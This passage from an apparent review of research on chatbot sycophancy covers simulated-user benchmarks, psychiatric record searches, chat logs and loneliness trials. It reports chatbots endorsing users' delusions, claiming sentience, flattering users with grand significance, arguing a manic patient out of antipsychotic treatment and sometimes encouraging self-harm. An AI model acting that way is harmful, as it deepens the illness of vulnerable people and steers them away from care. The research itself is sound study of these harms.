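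These differences also affected how much each chatbot's behaviour varied between users. A chatbot that scores near 1 with everybody can hardly treat vulnerable users worse. Grok and Llama did fairly badly with most kinds of user, while the behaviour of GPT-4o, GPT-5, both Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 3.7 depended more on who the user was and what they wanted. An average score is least informative for the second group because it hides which users get the bad replies.

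A further experiment found that a chatbot's concerning replies made its later ones modestly more concerning. The researchers took conversations in which a chatbot had given a clearly concerning reply, replaced that reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, by about 0.4 points on average, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. Mehta and colleagues had found in real logs that a chatbot's own messages predict its later ones, but they could not vary those messages to test for a causal effect.

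Ratings by 27 doctors only partly supported the automated judge's scores. On a sample of the exchanges, the doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with each other. The judge was therefore about as good as another doctor, but doctors often disagree about which replies are concerning.

### The same distress, with and without a delusion

An earlier test, psychosis-bench, compared users who stated a delusion openly with users who only hinted at it, but it had no healthy controls. For *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 scripted conversations in which a lonely or curious user develops a delusion and finally proposes to act on it. They ran the scripts on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 39.8% of the 128 runs, the model never suggested that the user seek help. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested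 help 4.56 times per conversation, out of a possible six, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.69 times.

Taken together, the models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion and the harmful plan. They endorsed delusions more, helped more with harmful requests, and less often suggested that the user seek help. This is a concern for real users because a person who believes that strangers are sending him signals may just ask a practical question about the signals.

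In a 2026 article in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Shen and colleagues compared replies to 79 prompts with psychotic content and 79 control prompts. The psychotic prompts were far more likely to draw an inappropriate reply. Part of the difference may arise because an ordinary message gives a chatbot few opportunities to say something harmful. Single prompts also can't show what happens after a chatbot has gone along with an idea for ten messages.

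In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems by simulating each user twice. They created 30 simulated users based on 40 reported cases. In one version, the user became increasingly distressed over 16 turns and finally mentioned self-harm, suicide or harm to others. In the other, the distress followed the same course, but the user also held a delusion, such as having a spiritual mission or having found a conscious AI. Both versions began with the same small talk. A chatbot should respond to the danger in both, so if it suggests help less often in one, that is hard to explain by saying the conversation was harmless.

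The six models fell into two groups when the user had a delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 validated it to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41% and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B in 53% to 61%. All six stayed below 6% in the other conversations, but this is limited reassurance because those users had expressed no delusion to validate.

OLMo and Qwen could both respond to danger, but often failed to when the danger was part of a delusion. During the dangerous final phase, OLMo suggested professional or social support at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. For Qwen, the rate fell from 37% to 11%. When asked to assess the distress, both models recognised it about equally often with and without the delusion.

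GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, suggested help more often when the user had a delusion, so obviously vulnerable users got extra protection. But Llama 3.3 70B often validated the delusion too. A user might read that his mission was real and that he should talk to a doctor, and nobody knows which message he would act on.

The weaker models may have stopped intervening because they kept accepting deluded users' beliefs. Aquilina and colleagues looked at runs of consecutive turns in which a model accepted what the user took for granted. Longer runs were associated with slightly more intervention when the user was only distressed (a correlation of 0.26), but considerably less when the user was also deluded (−0.44). Emotional validation was also associated with less intervention, but about equally whether or not the user was deluded, so it can't explain the difference.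 This suggests that validating beliefs contributes more than validating emotions to the harm specific to delusions, at least in these models. But these are only correlations, and a model that is bad at spotting delusions might both accept premises and fail to intervene for that reason.

A chatbot can avoid validating a user's delusions and still respond badly. In representative conversations with deluded users, Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed users' feelings more than GPT-5.5 did, although both were very safe by the other measures. A frightened person who feels dismissed may switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

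### When everyone gets the same reply

A chatbot can also put vulnerable users at greater risk without treating them any differently. To isolate this effect, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that anyone might ask, without saying who was asking. An AI judge rated each reply's safety twice on a scale of 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a specific profile. Professionals in health care and finance wrote the profiles. The most vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

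The same replies scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for a highly vulnerable one. For low-risk users, the scores stayed at 5 or rose to 6. The difference came entirely from the judge's view of what might happen if a person in that situation followed the advice.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users get better advice when they explain their situation, adding up to five personal facts to each question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but the ratings with and without the full profile still differed by about a point. Choosing better facts would probably not have helped much, because the facts users said they would mention were largely the ones professionals thought most relevant.

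These tests used ordinary advice, which was not necessarily flattering. The same reasoning should still apply to flattery, because its harm also depends on the user's situation. The size of the gap is less certain, because no experts checked the AI judge's ratings. The judge may also rate a reply lower simply because the user's profile includes worrying details such as debt and illness.

### Real transcripts and newer models

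Simulated conversations may miss much of what happens in real ones. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) therefore used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from their chatbots. Many of these people were probably also in Mehta and colleagues' study. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked it to write the next reply. They then moved on to the user's next message in the original transcript, so the model's reply never changed what the user said later. An AI judge checked the replies for 16 behaviours, each tested on a separate set of conversations.

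The table shows three of these behaviours for five models, as a percentage of replies.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Affirms the user | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 88.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 73.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 82.8 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 76.6 | 37.4 |

GPT-5.4 had almost stopped endorsing delusions but still affirmed the user in most replies. This fits the earlier evidence that praise and agreement are separate behaviours, which an overall sycophancy score might not distinguish.

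Newer models were not always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 61.9% of replies, compared with 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were not reliably safer either.

Longer conversations made some behaviours worse. With its usual context of up to 20 messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate rose to 41.1%. People who use a chatbot for hours a day will build up such histories much faster than others, so a heavy user may get worse replies than a light user who sends the same message, even if the chatbot infers nothing about either of them.

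In the original transcripts, 85.4% of replies endorsed delusions, far more than for any of the retested models, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen passages in which the behaviour occurred. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, endorsed delusions in only 36.7% of cases when retested. The retest also left out features of the original product, such as memory across conversations, so it may understate how often the product endorses delusions.

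The method may be too harsh on newer models, because each one had to continue a conversation in which an older model had often spent many messages encouraging the delusion. A more careful model might never have let the conversation get that far. The study also had no transcripts from unharmed users, so it can't show whether these models treat vulnerable users worse than anyone else.

Together, these tests cover models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, and the results often differ more between models than between kinds of user. Later models may behave much better or worse, and a result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

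### How far to trust simulated users

Most of the evidence so far depends on language models simulating users. In the SIM-VAIL study, doctors rated 80% of the simulated exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more realistic by giving each one a map of how symptoms and circumstances affect one another. For instance, anxiety might lead a person to avoid talking about his problems, which isolates him and makes the anxiety worse. They built these maps from 516 published psychotherapy cases. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity 4.60 out of 5 on average, higher than that of three rival systems, but rated them lower than the best rival for staying consistently in role.

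Li and colleagues then ran 42 simulated users through long conversations with three chatbots. Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-4o. Results from the replayed transcripts only partly match this ranking, so they give limited support for using simulations to rank chatbots. In the replays, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed slightly fewer, but the other three Gemini models endorsed more.

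Simulations are even weaker evidence of what happens to users. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts. One group was based on people who had posted often in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and a comparison group was based on people who had avoided mental-health forums. Over 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models, delusion-related language increased in the first group's conversations and stayed flat or fell in the comparison group's.

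This is only indirect evidence that chatbots affect vulnerable people more, because each "person" was another language model that had been shown five of somebody's posts and instructed to continue in the same style. After five posts about paranoia, such a model may write more and more about paranoia whatever the chatbot replies. The measure of delusion-related language may also partly track the subject of the conversation, because it came from a program trained to tell posts in the first kind of forum from posts in the second.

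Li and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated patient who seems realistic to a clinician may not change his mind for the same reasons as a real patient. Simulated users also keep talking until they reach the researchers' limit, whereas real users may get bored, fall asleep or show the conversation to someone else.

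## People prone to psychosis or mania

Evidence about real patients comes mainly from medical records, a statistic from OpenAI, the chat logs of people who came to harm, and case reports. Medical records are the best source for judging who is vulnerable, because researchers can search them without first selecting people who blame a chatbot. However, they include only what a doctor or nurse happened to write down.

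### Two searches of psychiatric records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched its records after seeing more patients with delusions about AI (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covers 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers looked for notes containing AI-related words, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes by hand, which left 73 patients. In 28 of them, using a chatbot seemed to have made the psychosis worse, which the researchers call AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no record of using a chatbot, and the other 17 had used one for ordinary tasks, such as finding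 recipes.

The 28 patients with AI psychosis made up 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care, which works out to about one patient every six weeks. Seventeen of them (61%) were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of the ordinary users and 29% of the patients whose delusions merely involved AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. People who have been ill for years may already have an explanation.

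Few of these patients seem to have been entirely well before their current episode. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Seventeen were in a first episode and 11 were not, so at least 14 of the 17 had a history of medication and at least 5 had been in hospital. Some of that medication may have been for the current episode, but many of these people had probably already sought help for something else, such as depression.

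The comparison between the groups is the closest thing here to evidence of a moderator in patients, but it may partly reflect how clinicians write notes. Long-term patients have more appointments, and so more chances for a note about ordinary chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe, to put them in the ordinary group. A doctor who sees someone in a first episode is looking for a cause and may be more likely to ask about late-night phone use. Either of these could produce the difference even if early psychosis made nobody more vulnerable to chatbots. All 73 patients had a psychotic disorder, so the study has no comparison group without one.

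Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 patients by the role the chatbot had played. For 18 it was an "amplifier", which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. For 6 it was the object of the delusion, and for 3 it was a "catalyst", which set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. The remaining patient fitted no category. The fourth category, "coauthor", covers harmful stories that user and chatbot develop together in a long dialogue, and it had no patients. This is odd, because coauthor is the category closest to the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. The most likely reason is that clinicians seldom read the conversations. If so, the notes are also a poor guide to how much the chatbot flattered the 18 amplifier patients.

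Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period made up 57% of the study, so 16 cases would have fallen in it if they were evenly spread. The excess fits the idea that a more flattering model did more damage, but many more people were using chatbots by then, and ChatGPT appears by name in the notes for only 15 cases. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish a cause.

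Østergaard and two colleagues had already done a similar search in Denmark. They searched the notes of 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both. The patients, whatever their diagnosis, had all had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The notes of 126 patients contained at least one of the terms, and two assessors judged that a chatbot had possibly harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Fewer than 5 patients had mania or a related state.

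The Danish criteria for harm were broad enough that a patient could count if a chatbot had stimulated a delusion or if the delusion was simply about a chatbot. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or for company. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard argues that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, while the researchers stress that the study does not document a direct causal link. The claim seems reasonable as advice to patients, because caution is a small burden, but 11 patients' notes are not enough to support it as a scientific finding.

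### Why the records give no rate among users

Neither study asked patients whether they used a chatbot. Only about 1 in 430 of the Danish patients had a note that mentioned one, in a period when ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of users. Nearly all of the patients' chatbot use must therefore be missing from the records, along with an unknown amount of harm. Leaving aside cases that clinicians wrongly blamed on a chatbot,

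recorded share of patients = share who use chatbots × share of those users harmed × share of harmed users whose clinician writes it down.

The Danish records show possible harm of any kind in 38 of 53,974 patients, or 0.07%. The rate among chatbot users also depends on how many patients used chatbots and what share of cases clinicians recorded, and nobody has measured either. If a third of the patients used chatbots and clinicians recorded one case in ten, there would have been 380 cases among about 18,000 users, a rate of about 2%. If two thirds used chatbots and clinicians recorded half the cases, the rate would be about 0.2%. These assumptions are invented, but both pairs seem possible.

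Another problem with the Vanderbilt percentage is that its denominator includes people treated for any mental health condition, although only those with a psychotic disorder could count as cases. The study doesn't provide the percentage among patients with psychotic disorders, which is more relevant to a person with psychosis. If one in twenty of the 215,712 patients had such a disorder, that percentage would be 0.26%, twenty times the published figure.

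### OpenAI's weekly estimate

OpenAI can see its users' conversations, so it can estimate what share of all users show signs of psychosis or mania, which hospitals cannot do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave an initial estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The company wrote detailed guides to what these conversations look like, asked outside clinicians to review the guides, and then measured how often real conversations matched them.

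OpenAI warned that the estimate might change substantially as its methods improved. Because such conversations are rare, a system that catches a useful share of them will also flag some harmless ones. The announcement gives no error rate, so the true figure could be considerably lower, or higher if the system misses many cases.

Shah and Morrin estimate that 560,000 ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania each week. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. The same percentage would then have meant about 630,000 people, but the update gives no new estimate for psychosis or mania, and the percentage may have changed. A weekly figure also doesn't give the yearly total, which would be 630,000 if the same people showed signs every week and about 33 million if different people did each week.

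The estimate also measures signs of illness rather than harm from ChatGPT. People with psychosis or bipolar disorder use chatbots too, so OpenAI would find such messages even if its product had no effect on anyone's health. It would be more useful to know how many of these users had a delusion that ChatGPT validated. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but not how common those replies were in ordinary use before or after the update.

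Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures. This is probably a coincidence, because one figure is the share of patients whose notes mention a problem at any time in more than three years, another is a share of users in one week, and the third is a share of messages. The 38 Danish patients also happen to be 0.07% of all the patients studied, although fewer than half of the 38 had delusions or mania.

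### The chat logs of 19 people

Chat logs show what a chatbot wrote, which clinical notes rarely do. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. They used a language model to label 28 kinds of behaviour in the messages. In a sample of 560 labels, 78% matched the majority view of human raters. Mehta and colleagues used almost the same messages to study how users and chatbots influenced each other.

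About half the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

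The overall figures for sycophancy are higher, given as more than 70% of the chatbot's messages in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. Both are hard to interpret because the researchers counted as sycophantic any message that summarised what the user had just said to signal understanding. More than a third of the chatbot's messages did this, but therapists do it too, and it need not imply agreement. The claims of grand significance are better evidence of flattery, and they were common enough to be worrying on their own.

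Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The sample is small, but even a few bad replies to such messages matter.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had studied a small group selected for having reported harm or delusional interactions, according to Singh (2026), in *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*. The company said the results reflected neither typical use nor its newest models. It is right about typical use, because journalists referred some of the participants and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Nobody can estimate from this sample how often conversations go wrong, and Moore and colleagues call it unrepresentative and say that such experiences may be rare.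 OpenAI is partly right about newer models. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and when researchers later replayed similar logs, GPT-5.4 endorsed far fewer delusions. Despite these limits, the study still documents what the chatbots wrote to these 19 people.

The study is more seriously limited on the question of who is vulnerable, because the researchers had no official diagnoses and only four of the 19 participants gave even their age or sex. Some participants may have had a long history of psychosis and others none.

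### What validation did in individual cases

Case reports can fill in some of the missing history. Shah and Morrin's patient, who became manic after taking psilocybin and other drugs, had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. But he had gambling debts and stress at work, and a parent had died a few years earlier. He gave his doctors a transcript that runs from soon after he took the drugs until he was waiting to be detained in hospital.

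Near the end, he asked ChatGPT what mania was. It replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and that he was there "checking in, wanting care". The reply treated his question as evidence against mania, although his doctors found that he had little insight beyond knowing that he couldn't sleep. When he asked why he was in hospital, ChatGPT suggested that other people could mistake his awakening for mania or psychosis, which gave him a reason to discount the people around him. In the worked example of the man with a scientific discovery, a reply like this would add another agreement and also make him take his friend's doubts less seriously.

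The chatbot sometimes gave him sensible advice rather than flattery. It told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Parts of the conversation might have scored quite well on a test for sensible suggestions alone. But the chatbot also offered him ideas for branding his revelations and discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic, which he at first refused. Refusing treatment is harmful in itself, whatever caused the mania.

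In hospital, his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT", and over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grand ideas faded. This doesn't show that removing the chatbot helped, because by then he was also taking the antipsychotic, sleeping with the help of medication and no longer using drugs. The patient described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", and probably no one can give a fairer account of its causes.

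Other reports also describe drugs, lost sleep or both. In *You're Not Crazy*, the woman who tried to reach her dead brother was taking a prescribed stimulant and had just been on call, with a "36-hour sleep deficit". In *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe AI psychosis occurring together with substance-induced psychosis. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* includes a 30-year-old software developer with paranoid delusions who had no psychiatric history and did not misuse substances, but who had insomnia and had been under several growing stresses before the episode. Lost sleep recurs in these accounts, but none can show whether it helped cause the illness or was an early symptom.

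### The dispute over cause

Heavy chatbot use can follow from illness as well as lead to it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who came to a clinic already believing that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of antipsychotic treatment, he had improved only a little. By then his parents had noticed he was more secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot clearly didn't start his psychosis. It might have kept it going by agreeing with him, or he might have turned to it because he was still ill and avoiding his family.

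Recorded cases could also rise because clinicians are paying more attention. The Danish notes mentioned possible harm more often over time, and in Aarhus University's *New research* Østergaard says part of the increase is probably due to staff being more aware of chatbots. If twice as many patients use chatbots and staff become twice as likely to record harm, recorded cases quadruple while the risk to each user stays the same. Østergaard still thinks the recorded cases are only "the tip of the iceberg". Both could be true, since staff may notice a larger share of cases than before but still miss most of them.

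The psychiatrist John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, doubts that the problem is as large as the news suggests. He expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). His impression is compatible with the Vanderbilt records, even though clinicians there reported a rise, because one recorded case every six weeks across a medical centre would not look like a wave to any single doctor. The absence of a wave is good evidence that chatbots are not making large numbers of people psychotic, but weak evidence about their effect on the few who are most susceptible.

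AI may only be supplying the content of delusions, as radio and television did, although an earlier version of the Vanderbilt paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, presented AI psychosis as a new clinical phenomenon. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who believed they were controlled by an "influencing machine" with parts such as invisible wires running to the bed. More recently, patients have reported that social media or their phones were reading their thoughts, according to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*.

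The Vanderbilt records partly support this objection. Equal numbers of patients had AI psychosis and delusions about AI with no recorded chatbot use, so a delusion about AI is not evidence that a chatbot caused it. But the patients with no recorded chatbot use were older, with a median age of 36.5 rather than 27.5, and fewer were in a first episode, which suggests that the two groups may differ in more than how their notes were worded. Unlike a radio, a chatbot also responds to the individual user and can add to the delusion.

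There is also stronger evidence that chatbots worsen an illness than that they start one. Bergson and colleagues identified 18 cases in which a chatbot amplified an illness and only 3 in which it was a catalyst. Even those 3 are uncertain, because the early signs of psychosis can go unnoticed for months, and a patient described as previously healthy may already have been falling ill. The transcripts and case reports make it likely that chatbots have prolonged or aggravated some episodes, for instance by arguing against treatment. It is much less certain that they have caused psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Jared Moore, who led the study of the 19 chat logs, as saying only that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

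None of these studies of real people isolates the effect of flattery. Chatbots are also available all night, write fluently, give wrong medical advice and sometimes claim to be conscious, and any of these might harm a person with psychosis even if the chatbot never praised or agreed with them. Much of the literature does not yet study patients. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

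Surveys can reach people at risk who have never seen a psychiatrist. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, asked people about their psychosis risk, how often and why they used generative AI, and whether their exchanges with it had involved potential delusions. Such a survey can compare people at higher and lower risk, which the hospital records can't do. But because participants answer all the questions at one time, it can't show whether the chatbot use or the unusual beliefs came first.

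Researchers could run an experiment without giving any patient a more flattering chatbot. They could recruit people with psychosis or bipolar disorder who already use a chatbot, give half of them a version that agrees less readily, and follow everyone's symptoms and sleep under medical supervision. If the less agreeable version helped these patients more than it helped users without such an illness, that would be direct evidence that flattery does more harm to vulnerable users. Hospital records may allow a rougher test. According to Singh, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4o in February 2026, so hospitals could check whether cases became rarer afterwards, allowing for changes in chatbot use and in how often staff ask about it. The Vanderbilt records end in April 2026, which is too soon to tell.

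## Isolated and grieving users

Researchers can study loneliness more directly than psychosis, because they can ask volunteers to talk to a chatbot every day for a month without putting most of them at serious risk. Several teams have now run randomised trials of this kind, but none seems to have done so with grieving people. The evidence on grieving people is mainly one detailed case report and some interviews.

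Loneliness is feeling that you lack company, while isolation is having few people to see or talk to. A widow with three daughters nearby may be lonely without being isolated, and a man who speaks to nobody all week may not feel lonely. The idea that friends protect people by voicing doubt concerns isolation, but most of the trials focus on loneliness, and they measured mood and social life rather than false beliefs. They can therefore show whether chatbots make people lonelier, but not whether flattery distorts the judgement of people who have nobody else to ask.

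### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial was a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports results for 981 adults, aged 40 on average, who used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a professional, rather distant voice, or spoke to a more expressive and responsive one. About a third chose their own topics. Another third received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the rest received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

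Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- time and closeness with family and friends, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, which covered distress at being separated from it and a feeling of needing it
- problematic use, from 1 to 5, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life

The average loneliness score was 2.22 at the start. Dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week, so few participants scored near the top of that scale.

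By the end of the trial, participants as a whole were very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot establish whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

The differences between conditions were small. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those using either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on loneliness than those who typed, and 0.07 to 0.11 lower on dependence. Personal prompts raised loneliness by 0.03 compared with freely chosen topics, but lowered dependence by 0.06. The loneliness score averages eight questions, so a difference of 0.04 is roughly equivalent to one participant in three moving one step on one question.

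Comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot also partly undoes the randomisation, because the conditions affected how long people talked. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, users of the distant voice 5.56 and users of the expressive voice 6.16. If an expressive voice does harm by keeping people talking, this comparison removes that harm from the result. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the expressive voice with no set topic.

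People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But the researchers didn't assign the extra time, so it may not have caused these differences. Suppose a woman's partner leaves her in the second week. By the fourth week she will probably be lonelier and have more empty evenings to spend with ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT has no effect on her. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start of the month doesn't account for the breakup.

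Heavy use was also fairly light compared with the cases in the previous section. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum about 28, whereas some people who developed delusions had talked to a chatbot for most of the night. Phang and colleagues report that only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined the trial completed it, and those who left may have had different experiences from those who stayed.

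### Which participants fared worse

A person who began the study one point lonelier than another finished 0.88 points lonelier on average, mostly because lonely people tend to stay lonely for a month whatever they do. The gap narrowed slightly, but this could be because people who score unusually high one day tend to score closer to their average the next time. Neither result shows that chatbots affect lonely people more than others.

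Several other traits predicted worse outcomes after adjustment for starting scores. People more prone to becoming attached to others ended up lonelier, as did those who tended to avoid their own emotions. People who had previously used companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, ended up more dependent, as did those who trusted the chatbot more. Women ended up socialising less than men. Fang and colleagues treat these analyses as exploratory, and with so many traits tested, a few would probably have looked important by chance. The study also had no chatbot-free group, so people prone to attachment might have become lonelier that month even without the chatbot.

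Participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite sex ended up 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent. These effects were larger than any from the main conditions. The researchers had assigned the male-sounding and female-sounding voices at random, so the result is closer to experimental evidence than the others in this set, and it can't be explained by the loneliest men choosing a woman's voice. However, it was one of many comparisons, and nobody had predicted it.

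Fang and colleagues found that a few conditions affected some kinds of people more than others, but not always in the expected direction. People who were more dependent after the first week ended up less dependent with the expressive voice than with text, although an emotionally engaging design might seem especially risky for them. But the researchers first measured dependence after that week of use, so the score was not really a starting trait. They also say that personal conversations further reduced socialising among people who already socialised little. That would be the kind of uneven harm at issue here, but the coefficient is −0.04, and a negative sign would normally mean that socialising fell more among the more sociable people.

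None of the nine conditions varied flattery. The researchers classified the chatbot's messages afterwards and found that it validated users' feelings in 15% of typed messages, 11% of those in the expressive voice and 9% of those in the distant voice. Typists were also slightly lonelier, but this is only weak evidence that validation does harm, because the two voice groups had almost the same loneliness scores even though the expressive voice was far more empathetic. Validating someone's feelings also isn't necessarily flattery.

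### Where emotional use is concentrated

Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT use outside the trial. They applied automated classifiers to more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, defined as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, with a random sample of voice mode users.

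Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most people showed most of these signs of emotional reliance in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The tenth of users who showed a given sign most often showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. So a developer looking at average conversations would see very little emotional reliance, even though some people relied on ChatGPT a great deal. Over three months, most heavy users showed these signs as often as before or less, while a small group showed them increasingly often. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the increase.

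A survey of 4,076 users similarly found that heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. This is some evidence that lonely people have more of the conversations in which flattery could do harm. It isn't evidence that they get more flattery, because the classifiers did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with users more than the facts warranted.

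### Does a chatbot's company help?

A much larger French trial did include a control group. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. People in the first group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the trial had 12,365 participants, and that those who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations but spent less time with friends and family.

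This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with chatbots can make people lonelier. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that such conversations might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", which sounds much like the effect of flattery. But the control group had no daily task, and people who examine their lives every evening for a month might become sadder even if they do it in a diary.

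Two other trials suggest that the topic does matter. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal prompts led to slightly more loneliness than free choice of topic. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics with a chatbot for four weeks. Those who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Everyone in both trials used a chatbot, so chatbot use alone can't explain these differences.

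Kirk and colleagues' trial mainly varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The 2,028 participants, who were representative of British adults, talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

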